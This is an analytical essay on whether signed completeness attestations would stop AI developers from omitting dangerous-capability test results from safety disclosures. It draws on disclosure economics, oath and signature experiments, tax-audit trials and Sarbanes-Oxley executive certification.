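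Suppose five developers have each tested a model for biological risk, and each model received a different score from 1, the safest, to 5. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent models average 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 4.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes, and everyone can infer that the last one scored 5.

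The argument requires customers to know that every developer has a result. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined what happens when customers don't know this. Suppose five more developers have never run the test, and their models would also average 3. Customers cannot tell them apart from developers that are hiding a result. In the new equilibrium, the developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 publish, while those with 4 and 5 stay silent along with the five untested ones. Customers rate every silent model at about 3.4, which makes the two riskiest models look safer than they are and the untested ones look slightly riskier than they are on average. Polinsky and Shavell write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) that firms with bad results "ride on the coattails" of firms that have none.

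The untested developers would like to prove that they have nothing to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell assume that these developers cannot hire an auditor to certify it, because a private auditor could not discover whether a firm has the information. They note that the state is better placed to find out, since it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal sanctions.

A completeness attestation could supply part of that missing proof. An untested developer can safely sign a statement that it holds no unpublished results, but a developer withholding a 4 or a 5 would have to lie to sign it. If the penalty is large enough to deter most such lies, customers and regulators can believe those who sign and suspect those who refuse of withholding results. If the penalty is trivial, readers learn nothing from the signatures because every developer signs.

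Disclosing that a test took place, even without its result, would also help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outside evaluators that developers agree to host, suggests that a contract could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that a result exists, which is a condition of the unravelling argument. This requirement may lead to fewer reviews, since, according to the same work, developers would probably host them more willingly when less becomes public.

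### When higher damages reduce disclosure

Dye's later model adds a duty to disclose and an investigator who sometimes discovers that a seller withheld information. Surprisingly, in a wide range of cases, sellers in the model disclose less often when damages rise or detection becomes more likely.

The reason lies in who receives the money. In Dye's 2015 draft, which sets out the mathematics, the seller pays damages to the buyers in proportion to how much they overpaid. Suppose that silence raises the price by $100, that the investigator catches one withholding seller in five, and that damages are twice the overpayment. The seller expects to pay $40 and keeps an average of $60, so silence still pays. In general it pays whenever

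detection probability × damages multiplier < 1.

Buyers expect some compensation if the seller has deceived them, so they will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it. That higher price gives more sellers a reason to stay silent.

Dye's finding applies more directly to private lawsuits by investors or customers than to AI laws. Under the American and European statutes, the developer pays a fine to the state, so its customers receive nothing that would make them willing to pay more. The fine also need not be smaller when the overpayment is smaller. In private lawsuits, the effect depends on expected damages being smaller than the overpayment.

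Enforcement can also make readers less suspicious. *No news is good news* models managers who decide over time when to reveal information. In the model, the risk of litigation may reduce the market's scepticism about silence. If people trust an AI regulator to catch omissions, they may likewise take a short report as a sign that there was little to include. A developer that believes it can escape detection benefits from that trust.

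### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

The analysis so far assumes that the developer already has results to publish or hide. Dye observes that a seller with a duty to disclose can also escape liability by never acquiring the information. This strategic ignorance is the main economic objection to heavier penalties for omission.

Polinsky and Shavell model a firm that can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to cause. For illustration, suppose a developer's test is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. The developer earns $16 million if it publishes a good result, $4 million if it publishes a bad one, and $9 million if customers know it has not tested.

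Under an enforced duty to disclose, a developer that tests earns $10 million on average, only $1 million more than if it had not tested, so it will not pay $3 million for the test.

If the developer can instead hide a bad result, customers become wary of every silent developer, and each earns, say, $7 million. A developer that tests earns $16 million half the time and $7 million the other half, an average of $11.5 million. That is $4.5 million more than it would earn without testing, so the $3 million test is worth running. The freedom to hide bad news makes testing more attractive because the developer avoids the worst outcome if it tests and faces more suspicion if it does not.

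A duty to publish may discourage testing even when the test is free, a case that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined in 1985. If a developer known to be untested earned $11 million in the example instead of $9 million, a duty to publish would make testing lose $1 million on average, before counting the price of the test.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple rule for when each is better. A duty to disclose gives buyers the bad results that firms would otherwise suppress, and lets them infer that a silent firm has no results to report. Firms run more tests if disclosure is voluntary, so they publish more good results, which attract buyers who would otherwise have stayed away.

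A safety regulator has reason to weigh these effects differently. Voluntary disclosure encourages developers to run more tests, but they publish the good results and withhold the bad ones, so the extra tests do little to help outsiders identify dangerous models. Also, most of the people at risk from an engineered pathogen are not the developer's customers, so they could not protect themselves by declining to buy.

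But the model leaves out a benefit of private testing. Its firms choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is, whereas an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability can still add safeguards or delay the launch. A test may therefore prevent harm even if the developer never discloses it, and penalties for omission could do serious harm if they stopped developers from running such tests.

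Theorists disagree about how far the objection applies to sellers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, though buyers may need to be free to keep silent. Since AI developers are sellers, his conclusion supports requiring them to disclose.

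*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers fit this description well, because engineers who have worked with a model for months may suspect what a formal test would find. The managers with the strongest suspicions then have the most to gain from cancelling the test. Letting developers stay silent does not guarantee enough testing either. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* finds that the incentive to investigate can be too weak under a voluntary rule when the party that might investigate lacks full bargaining power.

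*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2016) examines how strictly an agency should enforce disclosure rules. Its motivating case is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. In the model, an agency spends money to detect withheld information and fines the firms it catches. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. The best policy may therefore tolerate some selective reporting, and raising the probability of detection may not help even if monitoring is free. Where selectively reported information still has value to society, the best fine may be lower than the maximum.

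That result means the break-even table is not enough to choose the right penalty. A penalty large enough to stop a developer from hiding results could also lead it to produce fewer of them.

Companies can also run the test but avoid writing down what the results mean. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress records of danger unless they are required to document risks and outsiders scrutinize the documents. It cites common legal advice against describing hazards in writing. An investigator looking for an omitted result might find only a calendar entry for a meeting.

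### Requiring the test as well

One response is to make the test compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle. They argue that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, because the duty to disclose could then no longer discourage testing. A developer required to run the $3 million test in the example could only publish the result or hide it illegally.

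Their own examples show that the reply is incomplete, because regulators can require only the tests they know to ask for. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and need not test how poisonous the smoke is.

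The difficulty is greater for AI models, whose dangerous capabilities may be new. A law can require a test of whether a model helps people grow pathogens, but the result depends on how skilled the testers are, how long they try and whether they remove the safeguards. A developer that expects a bad result could meet the requirement by having inexperienced staff run a short test. Its officer could then truthfully attest that the report was complete.

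Providers can also game compulsory tests that have a pass mark. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that ordinary statistical tests do not account for what model providers stand to gain, and so often give non-compliant providers a reason to behave strategically. Any such test will sometimes pass a bad model. If passing is lucrative and an attempt costs little, a provider may submit a model it knows is non-compliant and hope for a lucky result. Its chances improve if it may try repeatedly and report only the last attempt, which is a good reason for a testing duty to cover every attempt.

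Setting the minimum too low also carries a risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts the technology, and finds that weak safety regulation can make products less safe. The model covers minimum safety levels, not disclosure. A weak testing duty might do similar damage if companies that would have tested more thoroughly settled for the legal minimum, but the model does not show that they would.

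Liability for harm gives firms a different reason to test. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Customers expect full compensation, so bad news does not deter them from buying, and the firm wants to know its likely costs when it sets a price. Under a negligence rule, mandatory disclosure can again discourage testing, because a firm that has taken due care pays nothing. Even under strict liability, a developer would have less reason to measure the risk of a catastrophe if it could not pay for all the damage.

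### Where a signature enters the calculation

The clearest effect of a signed attestation is to make it easier to prove that a company omitted a result on purpose. Without one, an investigator may find that a test is missing but be unable to show that anyone hid it deliberately, and many laws reserve their largest penalties for intentional violations. The signature does not change what the company gains by omitting the result.

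Suppose that a developer gains $10 million by deliberately omitting something from a disclosure, and that investigators find one omission in ten. The fine is $1 million for a careless omission and $200 million for a deliberate one. If investigators can prove intent in a tenth of the cases they find, the expected penalty is about $2 million, well below the gain. If a signed statement and the records behind it let them prove intent in half the cases, the expected penalty rises to just over $10 million and the omission is no longer profitable, even though the detection rate and the fines are unchanged. Under California's law, the signed statement would raise the expected penalty by less, because deliberate and careless violations share the same cap.

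The standard of proof also affects how people write. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models a seller who advises buyers and an authority that may fine the seller for misleading them. When the authority needs stronger proof to impose a fine, the advice becomes both more biased and less precise, because vagueness makes bias harder to punish. An attestation forces the developer to make at least one precise claim, that nothing material is missing, but it does not make the rest of the report clearer, and a vaguely worded result may count as disclosed.

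The second effect is on the person who signs. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) observed that penalties for environmental violations had begun to fall more often on individual employees and officers. A personal penalty gives the officer her own break-even point. If a successful launch would bring her a $500,000 bonus and she considers prosecution as bad as losing $5 million, she should refuse to sign a false statement once the chance of detection exceeds 10 per cent, even if the company would still profit from it.

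The company can try to buy her agreement. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, her expected loss is $250,000, and a company with $10 million to gain could easily add that to her pay. Personal penalties therefore deter most when the company cannot reimburse them. Prison is harder to compensate for than a fine. In Becker's analysis, a prison sentence of a given length also costs more to people who could have earned more outside, a group that includes most senior executives.

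Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk, while those who dislike it respond more to severity. A large company can treat a fine as one cost among many, but an officer stands to lose her only career or her liberty, so a severe sanction may influence her even when detection is unlikely.

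Finally, an officer who must make a reasonable inquiry before signing may find the contractor's forgotten pathogen result before a regulator gets involved. Becker's condition leaves out this benefit because it covers people who have already decided what to hide. But the inquiry may also alert managers that the signatory will learn about any test they commission, which gives those who fear the result a stronger reason to cancel the test.

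## Randomised experiments on signatures, oaths and threatened audits

In the economic model, a signature matters because the signatory can be penalised if someone later finds an omission. Psychologists have proposed that signing might also make people more honest when nobody will check, because it reminds them of their own moral standards. If so, an attestation would be useful even under a law with few investigators and low fines. Researchers have tested this idea by asking randomly chosen people to sign a statement or take an oath when they report something that affects their pay. Tax authorities have tested the alternative by warning randomly chosen taxpayers that they will be audited.

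### Signing before or after the form

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, argued that people should sign forms at the top, not at the bottom as most forms ask. They reasoned that signing first would remind people of honesty before they are tempted to lie, whereas by the bottom of the page they have already lied and found an excuse for it.

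In the first of three experiments, 101 students and employees at American universities had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, at $1 per correct answer. They then reported their score on a mock tax form, paid 20 per cent tax on the earnings and claimed their travel expenses. They appeared able to exaggerate undetected, but a hidden code let the researchers match each form to its puzzle worksheet. One group signed the form at the top, another signed at the bottom, and a third did not sign. Those who signed declared that they had examined the return carefully and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it was correct and complete, which closely resembled a completeness attestation with a knowledge qualifier.

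According to the paper, 37 per cent of those who signed first exaggerated their score, against 79 per cent of those who signed at the end and 64 per cent of those who never signed. In a second experiment, with 60 people, 37 per cent of those who signed first exaggerated, against 63 per cent of those who signed last. In the third, a car insurer that charged lower premiums to people who drove less asked customers for their odometer readings. On 13,488 completed forms, customers who promised at the top to tell the truth reported driving about 2,400 miles (10 per cent) more per car than those who promised at the end.

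Governments began to redesign forms because of these results, but other researchers could not reproduce them. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues ran six new experiments with 5,794 participants. All five of the original authors joined them for the last one, which repeated the first puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's results vary), whereas the original experiment had reported an effect of more than one standard deviation. None of the six experiments found a benefit from signing first, although the team varied the task, the size of the reward (up to $50), and whether people signed by hand or typed online. They also cite a trial by a local authority in the United Kingdom, which moved the signature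 on a real form and found no significant effect.

When Kristal and colleagues re-examined the insurance data, they noticed that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed. They published the data, and in 2021 the research blog Data Colada and a group of anonymous researchers showed that someone had fabricated it. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000, a pattern typical of a random number generator. Half of the rows were near copies of the other half in a different font. The journal retracted the paper that September in a notice headed *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021).

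The laboratory data are in doubt too. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023) presents evidence that someone moved participants between groups in the first experiment's spreadsheet. They say that Francesca Gino, an author of the 2012 paper, handled that experiment's data. She rejects their analysis and says in *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper* that it misrepresents how Excel records calculations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*).

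There is therefore no good reason to expect an AI developer's report to be more complete because the officer signs the first page instead of the last. Kristal and colleagues say they did not settle whether signing helps compared with not signing. Only one of their six experiments, in which people reported dice rolls, included a group that signed nothing, and that group reported much the same totals as the others.

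They also describe two field trials in which a government added a signature. In Guatemala, taxpayers saw an extra signature prompt in a pop-up window before filling in a return that they would also sign at the end. The prompt did not increase tax collection. In the United States, vendors had to declare their sales to the government on a form with no signature prompt. When the government added one at the beginning, the median amount declared went up. That trial is the closest of these to the AI proposal, because the declarations concerned business sales and the comparison group had no prompt at all. The published account gives no further statistics, so the increase could be due to chance.

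### Oaths and the wording that worked

People take an oath before they act but sign an attestation afterwards. The oath experiments are still relevant to attestations, because an officer who knows she must sign next month may behave in the meantime as though she had already promised to be honest.

Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, tested an oath in an experiment with 130 students from a leading French business school, who played a game for money. Each student saw the roll of a die and sent a partner a message saying what the number was. The partner then chose a number, and both players' pay depended on whether it matched the die. In one version, a successful lie earned the student an extra €0.30 and cost the partner €1.50. In the other, a successful lie earned each of them an extra €3.

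Before the game, an experimenter took each student in the oath group into a private office and offered them a form headed "Solemn oath". The students could refuse without losing any pay, but all 63 signed. Among students who were not offered the oath, 33 per cent told the lie that hurt their partner and 79 per cent told the lie that benefited both players. The oath cut the harmful lies by more than half but the mutually beneficial lies by only 14 per cent, which could be chance. Students who lied under oath reported being less happy afterwards than those who told the truth, whichever kind of lie they told, so the oath seems to have made even the mutually beneficial lies uncomfortable, though it did not prevent most of them.

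This is discouraging for safety disclosure, because a manager who leaves a bad test result out of a report may see the omission as a lie that benefits everybody. She may believe that the safeguards work, that customers want the product and that publishing the result would cause needless alarm.

Students of other subjects responded better to an oath than business students did. In an earlier experiment by Jacquemet and other researchers, an oath cut mutually beneficial lies from 60 per cent to about 37 per cent. The researchers speculate that business education, with its emphasis on "win-win" deals, leaves future managers with a stronger conflict of motives. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences could explain the gap.

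The earlier experiment also varied whether the instructions called a false message a "lie" or used neutral language. With the word "lie", the oath cut harmful lies from 36 per cent to 17 per cent. With neutral language, it cut them only from 42 per cent to 37 per cent and had no effect on mutually beneficial lies. People under oath apparently use any leeway the wording gives them.

The largest test of oath wording is *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that *Nature Human Behaviour* later published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. The 44 researchers proposed 98 ideas for oaths, chose 20 and added a plain promise to provide honest information. They randomly assigned 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to one of the 21 oaths or to no oath. Participants earned money in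 a sorting task, reported their income and owed 35 per cent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The researchers measured compliance as the share of actual income that people reported.

The table shows the results for some of the oaths, most of which added a statement to the plain promise. The last column shows whether each oath's effect on compliance was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

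| Oath | Average compliance | Participants who under-reported | Reliable gain over no oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Plain promise of honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Promise about the specific income figure to be reported | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
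| Dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% | Yes |
| I am an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| I swear upon my honour | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| To earn the trust of my fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

Ten of the 21 oaths produced a reliable improvement in compliance. The best one included the exact figure that people were about to report, and cut the share of tax lost from 21.9 per cent to 11.6 per cent. In the team's statistical model, it raised compliance by 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 points after correcting for the likelihood that the best result among many oaths was partly due to luck. The successful oaths mostly described what honesty required in this task or what dishonesty would do. Oaths about the signer's honour, character or standing with others had little effect.

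The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because none of the more specific oaths reliably beat the plain promise once the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The team also did not test whether the same words would have worked without a promise, so a printed reminder that misreporting is forbidden might have worked as well as an oath containing that reminder.

Participants complied slightly more if they took the oath immediately before reporting than if they took it before the sorting task (87.4 per cent against 85.0 per cent). Retyping the oath worked no better overall than ticking a box, but the most successful oath raised compliance by 12.6 points when people retyped it and by only 5.0 points when they ticked a box. People who have to write out "the income I earned in this task" may find it harder to sign without thinking. None of the groups that forecast the results,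 including behavioural scientists and people working in finance, identified the best oath, so a regulator that drafts an attestation by intuition could easily choose ineffective wording.

Other research has found similarly small benefits. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an analysis of 124 earlier results that put the average effect of honesty oaths, pledges and codes at 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' preference for positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports several experiments in different countries, with an average effect of 0.13. In one of them, the oath made people less honest, perhaps because they resented it. The paper also notes that earlier studies, especially those outside the laboratory, had failed to show that oaths work.

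### Letters that threaten an audit

A tax return resembles the proposed attestation much more than a promise made in a laboratory does, because the law punishes omissions and officials can check the return. Two large experiments changed how likely a check seemed without changing the legal duty or the penalties.

Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian describe the first of these experiments in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (2001). In 1995, the state of Minnesota sent 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers a letter saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". A control group received no letter. Both groups had to sign their returns, so any difference between them came from the threatened audit.

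Among low- and middle-income taxpayers, those who received the letter increased their reported tax from the previous year, relative to the control group. The increase was much larger among people with business or farm income, who had more opportunity to hide some of it. But among high-income taxpayers, the letter led to a sharp fall in reported tax relative to the control group. The economists suggest that wealthy, well-advised people see an audit as a negotiation and enter a low figure as an opening bid, knowing that the auditor may not find everything.

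A frontier developer is more like the high earners than the other taxpayers. It employs lawyers, knows far more than the regulator, and can expect a review to end in discussion instead of a fine. If it thinks an official will examine its transparency report, it might publish few details and add only what the official asks for. The public could then learn less than if the developer had expected no review.

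An attestation could make this tactic riskier for the developer, since an officer would already have signed a statement that the thin version was complete. But Minnesota's high earners used it even though they had signed their returns. The signature would discourage an opening bid only if the penalty applied to the report as first published, even when the developer supplied the missing results on request.

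The same Minnesota project also tested moral persuasion. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (2001) reports that other taxpayers received one of two letters, one describing the public services that taxes pay for and one saying that most people pay what they owe. Neither letter had much effect on what people reported. This is probably the cleanest comparison available between appealing to conscience and threatening an audit, because both kinds of letter went to taxpayers in one state in the same tax season. The audit threat did change what people reported, though the wealthiest group responded by reporting less. Neither moral letter asked for a promise, so a well-worded oath might have done better.

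In Denmark, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax agency on a larger experiment, published as *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The agency randomly selected about half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers for thorough, unannounced audits and did not audit the rest. Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the agency. The auditors found that taxpayers had left well under 1 per cent of this income off their returns, but around 40 per cent of the income that nobody else reported, such as profits from self-employment.

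The following year, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that the chance was one in two. Both the threats and having been audited the year before increased the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported, because people had hidden almost none of it.

The Danish result suggests that a signature and a penalty may not be enough. People had the same duty to declare all their income, and faced the same penalties, whether or not a third party also reported it. Yet they declared almost all the income that third parties reported and left out a large part of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the letters, because the agency did not randomly decide which income third parties would report, and the self-employed may differ from employees in other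 ways. Still, the gap is so large that differences between people are unlikely to explain most of it, and the true gap would be wider because auditors miss some hidden cash.

A test result that someone outside the AI developer also holds is like wages reported by an employer. If an outside laboratory ran the pathogen test and sent its own copy of the result to the regulator, the head of safety would gain little by omitting it. A test run by the developer's own staff is like the income of a self-employed plumber, which no one else reports. Attestations are most needed for these internal results, which are also where the Danish evidence gives the least reason to think that a legal duty and a penalty will produce a complete report without a serious chance of an audit.

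### From a taxpayer to an AI company

The sums at stake in the 21-oath experiment were tiny. Participants owed about 24 pence each on average and evaded 14.2 per cent of the total tax due, or £737.96, so the best oath persuaded some people to give up a few pence. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, warns in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that the results are difficult to generalise even to real tax evasion. Generalising them to a developer that stands to gain $10 million from an omission is much harder.

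In the French experiment, the oath failed to prevent the mutually beneficial lie, which paid the student ten times as much as the harmful one. Students may have kept lying because the reward was larger or because the lie hurt nobody, and the design cannot separate the two explanations. Either would apply to a company with a valuable product to launch.

Laboratory participants also faced no legal consequences for lying, so these experiments isolate the moral effect of a promise. They may understate the effect of a signature that prosecutors can use. The tax experiments involved real penalties, but everyone had the same legal duty whether or not they received a letter, so the results show only what the prospect of an audit adds to that duty. Measuring the effect of a legally binding signature would require a government to demand one from some people and not others, while keeping penalties and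 inspections the same. The American vendor trial came closest, but its results are reported in too little detail to rely on.

In the games, one person knew the true figure, signed the promise and kept the money. A company may also differ from the experiments by dividing these roles, so that an engineer knows the result, the head of safety signs and the shareholders gain. An oath puts pressure only on the conscience of the person who takes it, so it does not help to disclose a result she doesn't know about, such as one a contractor left in a folder. Separating the roles might help, because an officer whose pay does not depend on the launch has little reason to lie for the company. But it might also lead colleagues to keep bad news from her. None of these experiments could show which effect is stronger.

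The French students chose freely whether to sign, which is partly why the researchers expected the oath to bind them. A legally required attestation offers no such choice. An officer who signs one for every new model may also come to treat it as routine paperwork. Zickfeld and colleagues say further studies are needed to establish how long an oath's effect lasts.

Judgments of materiality are harder still, because a head of safety who decides that a troubling result is not "material" may sincerely believe it, especially if she would like it to be true, whereas a participant who misreports a die roll knows that the number is false. The oath experiments suggest that people take advantage of vague wording in this way. A statement that the report lists every dangerous-capability test run on the model should be harder to sign dishonestly than a statement that it omits nothing important, because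 the first leaves less to interpret. The report would be longer, since it would have to include crashed and repeated tests.

The tax experiments are closer to a developer's situation in another respect. People who evade tax usually leave income out, as a developer would leave out an unwelcome result, whereas people in the laboratory typed a false number. But taxpayers can hardly avoid earning the income they later hide, and participants in the games saw the die or did the work before reporting, while a developer can cancel a test and never learn the result. None of these experiments gave people a chance to avoid learning the truth, so they provide no evidence on whether an attestation would encourage strategic ignorance.

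A direct trial on frontier developers is unlikely to fill these gaps, because there are too few developers to divide into groups and compare. The evidence on real companies comes mainly from laws that made executives certify their firms' accounts, and researchers studying those laws have to compare firms that were not randomly assigned.

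## What happened when executives had to certify

In 2001 and 2002 the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed after reporting profits they had not made. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. This requirement resembles the one proposed for AI developers. Named people vouch for a long technical document that many employees helped write, and they can go to prison if they know it is false.

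### What the two officers sign

Section 302 of the Act requires both officers to certify every annual and quarterly report. According to Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances.

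The certificate's clause on omissions closely follows the anti-fraud rule at issue in *Macquarie*, so it covers half-truths but probably not silence about a required topic. The certificate is also limited to what the signer knows.

The rest of the certificate makes it harder for officers to stay uninformed on purpose. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) note in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies, that officers must also certify that they have evaluated the control systems meant to bring them material information, and that they have told the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency. In its summary *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, GAO, Congress's audit office, adds that companies must maintain and regularly evaluate procedures for recording and processing everything their reports have to contain. An AI developer under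 a similar rule would need a procedure for getting a contractor's test result to the head of safety, who would have to sign that she had checked whether the procedure worked.

Section 906 requires a second certificate, which is closer to an attestation of completeness. In it the officers state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act. A report that skipped a required topic would not fully comply, even if nothing in it was misleading. The statutory wording of this certificate has no knowledge qualifier, but knowledge is part of the offence. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* gives the two tiers of punishment:

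- An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- An officer who "willfully" certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $5 million, up to 20 years, or both.

Both tiers require knowledge, but they differ in the word "willfully", which courts often take to mean that the person knew her conduct was unlawful. These certificates usually cite the criminal statute in their heading, so an officer who signs one could hardly claim not to have known. The tiers are therefore less distinct than their penalties. Neither covers an officer who was only careless.

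### Signatures further down the company

A chief executive cannot check every figure in an annual report, but a legal commentary published by FindLaw advises that the officer should be able to explain why he or she believes each statement is accurate and complete. Many companies therefore ask division heads, accountants and lawyers to first sign internal certificates, known as sub-certifications. The Act does not require these certificates, but they give the chief executive something to rely on.

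At an AI company, the head of safety might ask each team leader to sign a list of every dangerous-capability test the team ran or commissioned. The leader who hired the contractor would then have to look for the pathogen result or sign a false list. This would help most with poor records, which an executive's signature alone does little to correct.

The arrangement can also protect executives more than it informs them. If every team leader signs "to my knowledge", the qualifiers accumulate, and an officer who receives 30 clean certificates has a good defence even if one is false. The certificates would also miss any team that nobody thought to include.

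### The summer of 2002

On 27 June 2002, a month before Congress passed the Act, the SEC began what amounted to a trial of certification. It ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, each with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, to file sworn statements about their recent reports. In its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, the SEC cited recent accounting irregularities and a wish to provide greater assurance. The form, preserved by the SEC Historical Society as *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), had officers swear that "to the best of my knowledge" the reports contained no untrue statements or misleading omissions. According to the law firm Proskauer, an officer who could not swear to this had to explain why, also under oath.

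Most of the companies had to certify by 14 August, and more than 95 per cent of them did so on time. CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002) reported that, in the SEC's final tally, 16 of 691 companies had failed to vouch adequately for their accounts, including Enron, WorldCom and Adelphia. The companies that failed to certify were either bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble, so letting executives explain under oath instead of certifying seems to have revealed little that was new.

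Financial economists used the order to test whether investors learned anything from the signatures. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that movements in the wider market do not explain. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined 688 companies and called certification a "non-event". Share prices did not react significantly when companies certified or when others missed the deadline. Trading volumes and price volatility did not change significantly either. Haslem explains in a university news article, *FSU researcher* (Yeager, 2007), that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

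*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) covers only the 40 companies under the order whose main business was commercial banking. All 40 certified, and the paper found that certification raised their share prices. The table shows average abnormal returns, with ranges that reflect different statistical methods.

| Banks | Day measured | Average abnormal return |
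|---|---|---|
| Banks under the order | The day each certified | 0.2% to 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| The first two to certify | 31 July | 2.2% to 2.45% |
| Those that had yet to certify | 31 July | 0.45% to 0.75% |
| Banks under the order | 31 July and own certification day combined | 0.85% to 1% |
| The 25 next largest banks, not under the order | The same days | No significant change |

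The results differ partly because the studies looked at different days. When the first two banks certified, investors may have concluded that the others would too, and bought the others' shares that day. By the time a later bank signed, its price already reflected the good news. A study that looked only at each bank's own certification day would have found no significant effect, which is what Bhattacharya and colleagues reported for companies in general.

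The 40 banks also made up only about 6 per cent of the companies facing the August deadline. If certification had raised the banks' share prices by 1 per cent and had no effect on the other companies, the average for the whole group would have risen by about 0.06 per cent, too little to notice.

Hirtle thinks that banks gained because outsiders find them hard to assess. Among the 40 banks, the gains were larger at those with more commercial loans, which are hard to judge from outside, and at those that the two main credit-rating agencies rated differently. This weakly supports certification in AI, where outsiders also struggle to judge what a company tells them. But the Federal Reserve already collected reports from these banks and spot-checked the figures behind them. Investors may trust a signature more when an official has access to the books, and few AI developers have comparable supervision.

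The bank result also relies heavily on one day in July, and the sample is small. Hirtle found that analysts' profit forecasts for the certifying banks drew closer together over the following year, compared with forecasts for the 25 smaller banks. But by then Sarbanes-Oxley had extended certification to all listed companies, including the smaller banks, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the signature.

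Studies of companies in general also disagree with one another. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same SEC order and found positive abnormal returns, on average, for firms whose officers certified. It attributes these returns to sworn statements making disclosure more credible and reducing the information gap between managers and owners.

An AI regulator would want to know whether officers became more honest, and share prices measure that only indirectly, by showing whether investors changed their minds. If the approaching deadline had led companies to correct their accounts quietly, the signature might not have moved the price. Investors could also welcome a false certificate. Officers of HealthSouth, which operated rehabilitation hospitals, swore to its accounts that August, and the accounts were fraudulent.

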